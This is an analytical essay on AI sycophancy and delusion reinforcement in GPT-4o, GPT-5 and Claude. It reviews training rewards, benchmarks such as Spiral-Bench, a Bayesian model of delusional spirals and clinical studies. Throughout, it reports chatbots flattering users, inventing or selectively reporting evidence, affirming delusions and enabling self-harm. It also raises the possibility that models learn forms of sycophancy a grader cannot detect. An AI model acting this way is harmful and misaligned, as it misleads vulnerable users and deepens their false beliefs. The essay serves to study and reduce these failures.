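Cases before and after HH rule out the April ratings reward as the sole cause of the delusions, but they do not rule out reward in general, because earlier versions of GPT-4o had also been trained on people's approval. In its first account, OpenAI said it generally uses thumbs ratings to train its models, which suggests that the April signal added to an existing practice. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, another LessWrong post, argues that training on human approval in itself makes a model lose touch with reality and leads some of its users to do the same.

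OpenAI's commercial aims could have pushed in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company, and that a series of updates that year had increased usage. If so, HH had more of a tendency that GG already had, and a case like Brooks's would be expected even after the rollback.

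This reply keeps the reward-based explanation viable, but makes the rollback a weaker test of it. If every version of GPT-4o learned from approval, delusion reinforcement under GG fits equally well with a habit from pretraining that no version's rewards had fully suppressed. A dose-response pattern, with more delusion reinforcement under HH than under GG on the same conversations, would help to decide between the two explanations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count nearly 50 mental health crises but do not sort them by version, so their count cannot show such a pattern. A GPT-4o that had never been trained on approval would be an even better comparison, but OpenAI has not released one.

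## Did training GPT-5 against sycophancy reduce delusion reinforcement?

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and it reinforced delusions much less in the most detailed comparison of the two. But at least part of that comparison dates from early October, around the time OpenAI updated GPT-5 to handle mania and psychosis better. The August version, which had the training against sycophancy but not the later update, looks only somewhat better than GPT-4o, and the evidence for even that improvement is weak.

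### A penalty for sycophancy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) briefly describes the method. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It then used the scores as a reward signal in training, presumably so that more sycophantic replies earned less reward. In April, the company had relied partly on a new system prompt to reduce sycophancy, but it notes that system prompts affect replies less than post-training does.

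OpenAI added a training signal against sycophancy rather than removing a suspected cause. The description doesn't mention removing any reward, so GPT-5 may have kept learning from users' approval while the new signal pushed the other way. Approval still shaped ChatGPT's router, which decides which version of GPT-5 answers a message and learned partly from which replies users preferred.

OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5: the fast gpt-5-main, which answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it replies. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could prompt a bad reply. The live test used a random sample of replies from early A/B trials.

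| Model | Test | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Offline | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | Offline | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Offline | 0.040 |
| gpt-5-main | Live, free users | 69% less common than with GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main | Live, paid users | 75% less common than with GPT-4o |

The offline score for gpt-5-main is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the fall in live use, so sycophancy as OpenAI measured it almost certainly declined. The low score for gpt-5-thinking is harder to interpret because OpenAI gives no sycophancy score for its predecessor, the reasoning model o3. It may have little to do with the new training.

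OpenAI does not explain the scale or say whether the grader that scored these tests also supplied the reward in training. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned forms of sycophancy that the grader does not detect. For example, a grader that mainly detects lavish praise would train a model to agree more calmly. A chatbot could then score well while calmly explaining the supposed message in the number plates a user saw that day.

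The live figures are also weak evidence about delusions, because such conversations are rare. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. The company reported a much smaller improvement for mental health emergencies, where GPT-5 produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies than GPT-4o (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). The same post describes a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by "curiously exploring" it, which does not require flattery.

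### Why less sycophancy should mean fewer delusions

We still have a theoretical reason to expect the penalty to help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a user who reasons perfectly yet ends up convinced of something false.

The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot truthfully reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies is π. At first, the user takes every reply to be impartial.

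In the simulations vaccines are in fact safe. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming; if vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round. Suppose the user starts at 50%, says she is worried about the flu shot, and both pieces of evidence that day are reassuring. An impartial chatbot reports one of them, and her belief that vaccines are dangerous falls:

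P(dangerous | reassuring reply) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4.

A sycophantic chatbot invents an alarming finding instead, and her belief rises:

P(dangerous | alarming reply) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

She now has a 60% chance of voicing the fear in the next round, which would prompt another alarming reply. Each alarming reply multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so after twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. Nothing in the model favours the false belief, so if she had begun by saying that vaccines are safe, the same process could have made her too confident of that.

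The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users should ever reach the threshold. The rate was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. A chatbot that invented findings at random also caused spirals, but fewer than one that invented findings to match the user's opinion.

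One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can still choose which truths to report. With two pieces of evidence, the chance that at least one is alarming is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, although vaccines are safe. A chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies can therefore support the user's fear 64% of the time when she voices it. When she says vaccines are safe, it reports something alarming only if both pieces are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. If her belief in the danger is *p*, the chance of an alarming reply is

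0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*),

which passes one half when *p* is about 71%. Below that point, true evidence tends to bring her back towards the truth. Above it, the selection of true evidence tends to drive her further away. An undecided user who happens to receive three alarming replies in a row is already at 77%.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so, and who estimates that rate, π, during the conversation. She discounts agreement, but she cannot ignore it completely while some replies may be honest. If she thinks half of them are sycophantic, an alarming reply to her fear raises her belief from 50% to about 53%, compared with 60% for an unsuspecting user. An unlucky run can still mislead her. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with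 an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels she noticed the pattern quickly and stopped trusting the chatbot. The chatbot that never lied misled informed users more often than the one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

The remaining risk for informed users is small because Bayes' rule limits how often someone who correctly understands the source of her evidence can be badly misled. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, her chance of going from 50% to 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk can harm many people when a product has close to a billion users.

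### From the simulation to real users

The simulation shows that sycophancy alone can mislead a perfect reasoner, so a delusional spiral does not prove that the user was careless. The simulation cannot show that sycophancy caused any actual case, because the researchers made it part of the model. They also chose the probabilities arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them.

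Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while a real one can ask a doctor or, as Allan Brooks did, a rival chatbot. But many of the people at greatest risk are already reasoning poorly. In the hospital records examined in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common among patients in their first psychotic episode.

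An experiment with 557 people supports part of the theory, at least for a puzzle with little at stake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences, starting from the example 2-4-6. People tend to test only sequences that fit their first guess, and a chatbot that supplies more such sequences makes them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. An ordinary language model suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People found the rule five times as often when the examples came from an unbiased sample.

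Real chat logs also show signs of a feedback loop. Mehta and colleagues fitted their statistical model twice, once with influence running only from user to chatbot and once with influence in both directions, and the two-way version fitted far better (χ² = 2,988, three degrees of freedom). This suggests that chatbots' delusional messages made users' later ones more likely, but it does not establish that sycophancy was the reason.

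None of this shows where sycophancy comes from. Chandra and colleagues say it emerges from RLHF, but they take this claim from earlier research. Their model represents sycophancy as a number, π, so a chatbot with π = 0.6 misleads the user equally often whether it learned to agree from rewards or from human text.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same conversations

If the theory is right, GPT-5 should have reinforced fewer delusions than GPT-4o. The best-known test for delusion reinforcement is Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech created in 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains that another language model, Kimi-K2, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each with the tested model. GPT-5 then grades the tested model's replies, giving credit for protective behaviour, such as contradicting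 harmful claims, and marking down risky behaviour, such as affirming delusions. A weighted average of the grades gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

GPT-5 scored highest in the first Spiral-Bench results, with 87, although it was also the judge. The older o3 scored above 86. OpenAI describes the sycophancy reward only for GPT-5, so o3's score suggests that a model can do well on this test without it. Results also depend on the simulated user. *AI Induced Psychosis* found that Claude 4 Sonnet, which did poorly on Spiral-Bench, did quite well with a different set of characters.

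A research team later adapted Spiral-Bench to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 more closely. Kimi-K2 still played the user, and the team chose 14 of the opening prompts. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four covered other subjects, such as AI consciousness. In one prompt, a user who has slept for two hours sees meaning in where the elevators stop and asks for a work plan to match. The researchers ran each prompt on both models, through both ChatGPT's chat interface and the API, the connection that software developers use. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

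Two research assistants checked each conversation for four negative behaviours (delusion reinforcement, sycophancy, escalation and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They rated every instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn, which can exceed 3 because one reply may contain several instances.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, chat | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
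|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All negative behaviour | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| All positive behaviour | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |

In the chat interface, which most people use, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake official denial. Positive behaviour rose only from 2.39 with GPT-4o to 3.22 with GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance because both figures have standard errors of about 0.7. GPT-5 mostly stopped reinforcing delusions but didn't do much more to challenge them, and it was still sycophantic nearly once per turn. On open-ended intellectual questions, the kind of conversation that drew in Brooks, it behaved much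 more like GPT-4o, though this finding is based on very few conversations.

In the chat interface, delusion reinforcement fell by 70% but sycophancy fell by only 53%, the smallest proportional drop among the negative behaviours. This is odd if the sycophancy penalty caused the whole improvement. A feedback loop could explain it, because slightly less agreement early on would leave the simulated user with fewer delusions for the chatbot to reinforce later. The two models behaved similarly in the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half, which is consistent with a feedback loop. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-5 had learned to recognise mounting signs of illness, which was the aim of OpenAI's October update.

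GPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the chat interface, while GPT-5 scored about the same in both. The researchers could not tell why. ChatGPT may have used a different system prompt or extra safety filters, or it may have passed sensitive messages from GPT-4o to a safer model. In the last case, some replies counted as GPT-4o's came from another model, and the table understates the difference between the two models.

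The two assistants who graded the replies often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.48 for whether a turn contained delusion reinforcement and only 0.20 for sycophancy. Averaging over 280 turns for each column removes much of the random error, but not any bias the assistants shared. They probably knew which model they were grading, because some of their notes compare the two by name. GPT-5, as a third grader, agreed with them about whether positive or negative behaviour predominated in each column, but in half of the conversations it was grading its own replies.

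### August or October?

Spiral-Bench had already tested the chat version of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August, so the researchers could compare results on the same 14 prompts about two months apart. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by early October positive behaviour clearly outweighed negative. GPT-4o's behaviour had hardly changed, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

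OpenAI's update of 3 October probably explains the change between August and October. It targeted conversations about mental distress, and the August model had scored only 0.273 out of 1 on the company's new mental health test, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The sycophancy penalty had been part of GPT-5 from the start, so it cannot explain that change. GPT-5's score of 87 on Spiral-Bench in August probably belongs to the reasoning version, one of several models called GPT-5, which would explain why it seems to conflict with the 0.273.

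The August model alone is a better test of the penalty. Its ratio of ten to one was bad, but GPT-4o's was over forty to one through the API in October. The August model may therefore have been an improvement over GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did the grading for the first ratio and people did it for the second.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* is a more careful test of the same period. Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis and 79 matched messages that did not. On 28 and 29 August they sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT, using a fresh session each time. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

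With GPT-4o, the odds of a worse rating were 14 times higher for a psychotic message than for its control (95% confidence interval 6 to 37). With the paid version of GPT-5, they were 9 times higher (4 to 21). The estimate is lower for GPT-5, but the intervals overlap so much that the data are consistent with a large improvement or none. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*) that the team had seen no difference between the two. The free version did worst, with odds 43 times higher (18 to 113), although OpenAI had measured a 69% fall in sycophancy among free users. The 43-fold and 69% figures may not describe the same model, since ChatGPT gives users a smaller version of GPT-5 once they reach a usage limit.

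Shen's team tested only single replies, so their study could not detect a benefit that appears only after ten turns. The 20-turn conversations had also shown little difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the first reply. Jutla similarly says that testing single messages may underestimate how badly ChatGPT does in long conversations.

### What the penalty says about the original rewards

The fall in sycophancy shows that rewards can control it, but not that rewards produced it, because a penalty can reduce a behavior whatever its cause. The fall in delusion reinforcement is even harder to attribute, because GPT-5 was a new model and OpenAI had changed much more than one reward. OpenAI trained it with a method called safe-completions, which judges whether a reply is safe instead of whether the request should be refused, and also worked to reduce false statements. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main's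 factual claims contained errors 26% less often than GPT-4o's, and that 44% fewer of its replies contained a major error. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, invented evidence caused delusional spirals even without sycophancy, so greater accuracy alone could have made GPT-5 somewhat safer.

OpenAI could isolate the effect of the sycophancy penalty by training two copies of GPT-5 that differ only in whether the penalty is used, then testing both on the same delusional conversations. It ran controlled experiments of this kind for safe-completions but has reported none for sycophancy. Finding the stage of training at which delusion reinforcement began would also require testing the base model and each later checkpoint.

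Sycophancy and delusion reinforcement did not clearly fall together in the August evidence. Sycophancy dropped by about two-thirds, while poor replies in mental health emergencies fell by little more than a quarter, and clinicians could not reliably tell GPT-5's performance from GPT-4o's. If delusion reinforcement were only a form of sycophancy, the penalty should have reduced it more. This is slight evidence that chatbots also go along with delusions out of a more general habit of accepting a conversation's premise, which they could have learned in pretraining. But the grader may have penalised only praise and missed quiet agreement. In that case, GPT-5 could still have learned to accept delusions from the older rewards, and the new penalty would have done little to prevent it.

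## What changed when models were taught to recognise mania and psychosis?

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to users who show signs of mania or psychosis. The update almost certainly reduced delusion reinforcement, but the size of the effect is less certain, as bad replies fell by between 39% and about 90% depending on the measure. Comparing GPT-5 before and after the update also provides useful evidence about causes, because OpenAI released the two versions seven weeks apart and had already trained the earlier one against sycophancy.

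### The written guidance

On 27 October, OpenAI (2025) extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, to cover delusions and mania. The model should affirm what a user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress, and should try to recognise signs of delusion or mania. Neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override this section.

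OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who believes television newscasters can read his thoughts. If he seems calm, a good reply is to ask whether he has ever had a thought the newscasters did not mention. If he says the belief is stressing him and asks why they are targeting him, OpenAI counts the same reply as a minor failure because it ignores his distress. In that case, the model should suggest that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts. In another example, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The model should encourage her to rest and talk to someone first. Praising her energy and listing cheap flights would break the rule.

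The approved reply to the calm user nearly accepts his premise, since it begins by saying "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link". OpenAI also published a much firmer reply to a frightened user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. That reply states plainly that no aircraft can do that.

Psychiatrists face the same choice. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinical ideal as "non-collusive empathy", acknowledging a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion. Psychiatrists question the belief only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship. Anyone grading a chatbot therefore has to tell a gentle question from a partial endorsement, and experts will sometimes disagree.

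Anthropic's *System Prompts* page includes similar guidance in the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. If Claude notices signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved and share its concerns openly. It should also watch for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality, presumably so that Claude does not treat every unusual opinion as a symptom.

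### How a rule becomes behaviour

Claude reads its system prompt at the start of every conversation in Anthropic's apps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), by contrast, says the Model Spec's main readers are people rather than models, and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The October update had been running for more than three weeks when OpenAI published the new wording on delusions.

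The training relied on more detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. For the flight to Iceland, a taxonomy might list lack of sleep, sudden insight and impulsive travel as signs of possible mania, and then describe good and bad replies. The model could learn to imitate a clinician's ideal reply through supervised fine-tuning, or a second model could score the first model's replies against the taxonomy and supply a reward. OpenAI says only that it post-trained the model, so outsiders don't know how much it used either method. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or gave advice.

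In a December 2025 post on users' well-being, Anthropic says it also uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for appropriate answers. It defines "appropriate" partly through people's feedback on how Claude should act and partly through data based on Anthropic's own view of Claude's ideal character. The fix therefore relies in part on human preferences, which are also a suspected cause of the problem.

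OpenAI says that training may lag behind the Model Spec, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to cover rare situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. One that had learned to react to phrases such as "two nights of no sleep" might do well on a test of obvious emergencies, yet fail to recognise delusion in a well-rested user who has spent three weeks calmly explaining a new theory of physics.

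### How much did the October update help?

OpenAI reported three results for conversations about psychosis, mania and related symptoms. The results look more similar when each is expressed as a fall in bad replies.

| Evidence | Compared with | OpenAI's result | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% | About 90% |
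| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer non-compliant replies | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies | 39% |

For the automated test, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. An update aimed at those weaknesses should help more on this test than in ordinary use, where the failures are more varied. The estimate from real traffic is closer to what users experience, but it depends on finding very rare conversations, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of them. By then OpenAI had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models, so retraining may not account for the whole 65%.

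The clinicians' figure is surprisingly low, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have been easier to beat. OpenAI had already reported that the original GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of those that remained, the total reduction would be

1 − (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 74%,

almost twice what the clinicians found. The earlier figure may not apply to these conversations, or the clinicians may have objected to replies that the taxonomies allow.

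Disagreement among the clinicians could explain much of the gap too. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgments. Suppose each clinician independently misjudges 15% of replies. Two of them will then agree about 74.5% of the time, and if the true share of bad replies is *p*, the share they report will be

0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*).

If 30% of GPT-4o's replies were bad and the new model had 74% fewer, or about 8%, the clinicians would report 36% and 20%, a fall of only 43%. Random mistakes make a good model look worse because it has more good replies to misjudge. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind its 39%, so nobody can make this correction with real numbers.

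Errors of this kind don't explain everything. OpenAI reported the same pair of results for suicide and self-harm, and for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot).

| Subject | Fall in bad replies on the automated test, against August GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | About 90% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 52% |

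The clinicians saw the most improvement where the automated test found the least. This could be because the starting models were different, as OpenAI had been working on suicide and self-harm for longer, or because the automated grader rewards things that matter less to clinicians.

In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the jump from 27% to 92% reflects overfitting, or even training on the test. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does much worse on new ones. OpenAI has not said that it trained on the test, but the taxonomies shaped both the training and the grading, so some overfitting is likely. Mowshowitz still calls the update clear progress. He adds that bad outcomes may not fall as much as bad replies, since the new behaviour may often begin after some harm has occurred.

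Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because between August and October the model also improved greatly on the adapted Spiral-Bench prompts, which OpenAI had not written. The true effect is probably large, but well below the 90% on OpenAI's own test.

### A targeted change

The addendum to GPT-5's system card shows what else changed between the two versions. OpenAI scored both on 13 kinds of disallowed content, including these seven. A score of 1 means the model never broke the relevant policy.

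| Test | 15 August | 3 October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 | −5% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

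The two largest gains came in areas that OpenAI had tried to improve, while scores for hate and extremism barely changed. This looks like the effect of targeted training, although some unrelated categories also improved a good deal. The mental health and emotional reliance tests were new, so they had more room for improvement. Luck in choosing the test cases cannot explain the result, because OpenAI reran the August model on the finished tests.

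The addendum also counts against one alternative explanation, that the update reduced delusion reinforcement by making the model more accurate in general. The October version was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where its rate of false answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

A new base model is also an unlikely explanation. Seven weeks is a short time, and OpenAI describes both models as versions of GPT-5 Instant, so they probably share the same pretraining. If so, post-training alone can turn a model that usually fails this test into one that usually passes. But training a model against a behaviour doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

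### Is delusion reinforcement separate from sycophancy?

The August model was trained against sycophancy but still failed nearly three-quarters of the mental health test, scoring 0.273. This adds to the evidence that delusion reinforcement is not simply a form of sycophancy, which makes the August score more informative about causes than the October model's 0.926.

However, the test does not show how much the earlier training had helped, because OpenAI has not published a GPT-4o score for it. A score of 0.27 would mean the sycophancy penalty made no difference in these conversations, while 0.05 would mean it helped noticeably but left many failures. The August model's score of 0.273 may also be low partly because OpenAI chose test cases that its existing models had handled badly.

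The test may also give low scores to replies that don't reinforce a delusion. A chatbot that books the flight to Iceland without comment has missed a sign of mania, but it has not endorsed the user's belief in universal truths. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more warnings and referrals rather than less reinforcement.

The addendum does not include the October model's score on OpenAI's sycophancy test, which would be very useful here. If sycophancy stayed at its August level while the mental health score more than tripled, the two behaviours would be largely separable. If sycophancy also fell sharply, the update may have worked by making the model less agreeable in general.

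Anthropic tested Claude models for both sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions, with one Claude model playing a user across dozens of exchanges and another judging the replies. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both behaviours. This fits a shared cause, but it would also happen if Anthropic trained against both at once, and its post doesn't describe the training in enough detail to tell.

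The evidence so far suggests that sycophancy and delusion reinforcement are partly separate. A developer can apparently reduce sycophancy a lot and leave much of the delusion reinforcement in place, at least when its sycophancy grader checks for the wrong things. But the two behaviours overlap, since accepting a user's premise can be a subtle way of telling them what they want to hear.

### Claude in conversations that had already gone wrong

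Anthropic also tested whether its newer models could recover from an older model's mistakes by having them continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback. In a broad set of older chats where Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these chats for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, and Opus did not necessarily fail in the other 90%. Anthropic still concludes that all three models have significant room for improvement.

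Its explanation is that the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. The pretraining-based explanation predicts this, because a model trained to continue text tends to keep a character's behaviour stable. It also matches the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues found in real logs.

Post-training still matters a great deal. Haiku 4.5 did almost four times as well as the larger Opus 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushing back. Testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus, accepting a trade-off between friendliness and resistance to sycophancy. In a similar test with conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. The two sets of chats differ too much for a direct comparison, but with strong enough training,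 a model can clearly change direction despite an unhelpful conversation history.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

Aquilina and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether chatbots fail users in crisis because they don't detect the crisis, or because they detect it but continue as before. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 public accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Some were emotionally dependent on an AI, some thought an AI was conscious or godlike, and others believed they had a spiritual mission. A language model played each user for 16 turns, moving from casual conversation through growing distress to talk of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

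Each fictional user had two versions, one with the delusion and one without. Both began with the same casual messages and became distressed on the same schedule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the delusion fairly well. A separate model judged whether each reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to help, and its scores on all three agreed substantially with human ratings. The experiment covered six chatbots and 4,200 conversations.

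With only a minimal system prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies to the deluded users. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) in 53% to 61%. Anthropic's published system prompt applies to its apps, not its API, so Haiku's low rate probably came from its training.

Delusions also made some models less likely to suggest help. In the last four turns, when the danger was greatest, OLMo suggested help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but only 22% of those with one. Qwen's rate fell from 37% to 11%. But GPT-5.5, Claude and the larger Llama suggested help more often when the user was deluded.

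The weaker models had detected the distress. In another set of conversations, the researchers asked each model to assess the user's distress before it replied. In the last four turns, the models rated the distress as moderate in 94% to 100% of cases without a delusion and 88% to 99% of those with one. Aquilina and colleagues call the difference between these ratings and the models' replies the "recognition-intervention gap".

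The name is slightly too strong, because recognising distress is not the same as recognising a delusion. When asked directly about delusions, OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, so it may have failed to act partly because it did not recognise them. Qwen shows the gap more clearly. It identified delusions well when asked, with an F1 score of 0.87 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect), but it confirmed delusions in more than half of its replies when it was not asked.

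The researchers then tried to close the gap in the four open models by adding a step before each reply.

| Step before the reply | Effect |
|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | Less harm enabled in ordinary distress, almost no benefit with a delusion |
| Assess whether the user is deluded | No clear reduction in delusion confirmation |
| Assess delusion, then recommend how to reply | Significantly less delusion confirmation |
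| Recommend how to reply, without an assessment | No more suggestions of help than before |
| Summarise the conversation | Fewer suggestions of help |

When there was no delusion, assessing distress reduced the odds that a reply enabled harm, multiplying them by 0.36. When there was a delusion, the odds barely changed, because the combined multiplier was about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69). In one case, a model correctly identified the user's distress but still wrote a reply that enabled passive self-harm.

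A fixed safety prompt, which resembles Anthropic's approach more than the other steps do, raised the odds of suggesting help by about 70% but did not clearly reduce how much the model confirmed delusions. These comparisons are imperfect because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so the conversations soon diverged. The best method needs a model that can recognise delusions, but Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary turns.

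The open models could evidently write better replies than they usually did, but needed to be prompted. Targeted post-training may teach a model to treat a delusion as a warning sign without being told to check, which would explain how OpenAI improved GPT-5 so much in seven weeks.

### What kind of agreement does the damage?

Aquilina and colleagues also looked at runs of replies that showed different kinds of sycophancy. Comforting the user reduced later suggestions of help about equally whether or not the user was deluded. But longer runs of accepting the user's premises went with fewer suggestions of help in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more in the others (+0.26). The researchers say each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later.

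This helps explain how a model could become less flattering but remain dangerous if its developer mainly penalised praise. The pattern also fits the pretraining-based explanation, but it is only a correlation, and training a model to please people might also lead it to accept their premises.

Aquilina and colleagues blame training on human preferences for making chatbots agreeable. They suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude may have received preference data that rewards comforting a user while refusing to endorse the delusion, which general safety training does not include. The October update offers some support for this, because OpenAI's clinicians wrote replies of that kind and the updated model's score rose. If the other chatbots lacked such data, then their post-training failed to suppress the behaviour, but this would not show that rewards created it. All six chatbots had been through both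 pretraining and post-training, so the experiment cannot establish which stage caused the behaviour.

### Developers' tests in 2026

OpenAI soon needed harder tests because its models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones, which used a fixed dialogue and graded only the final reply. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and a grader checks every reply. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all of these tests, which cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI used them again for its next model, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

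By October 2026, OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. This is a large improvement, but the figures are for single replies. If 1% of replies break the policy and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that chance lower. The scores also concern self-harm, so they are only indirect evidence about delusions.

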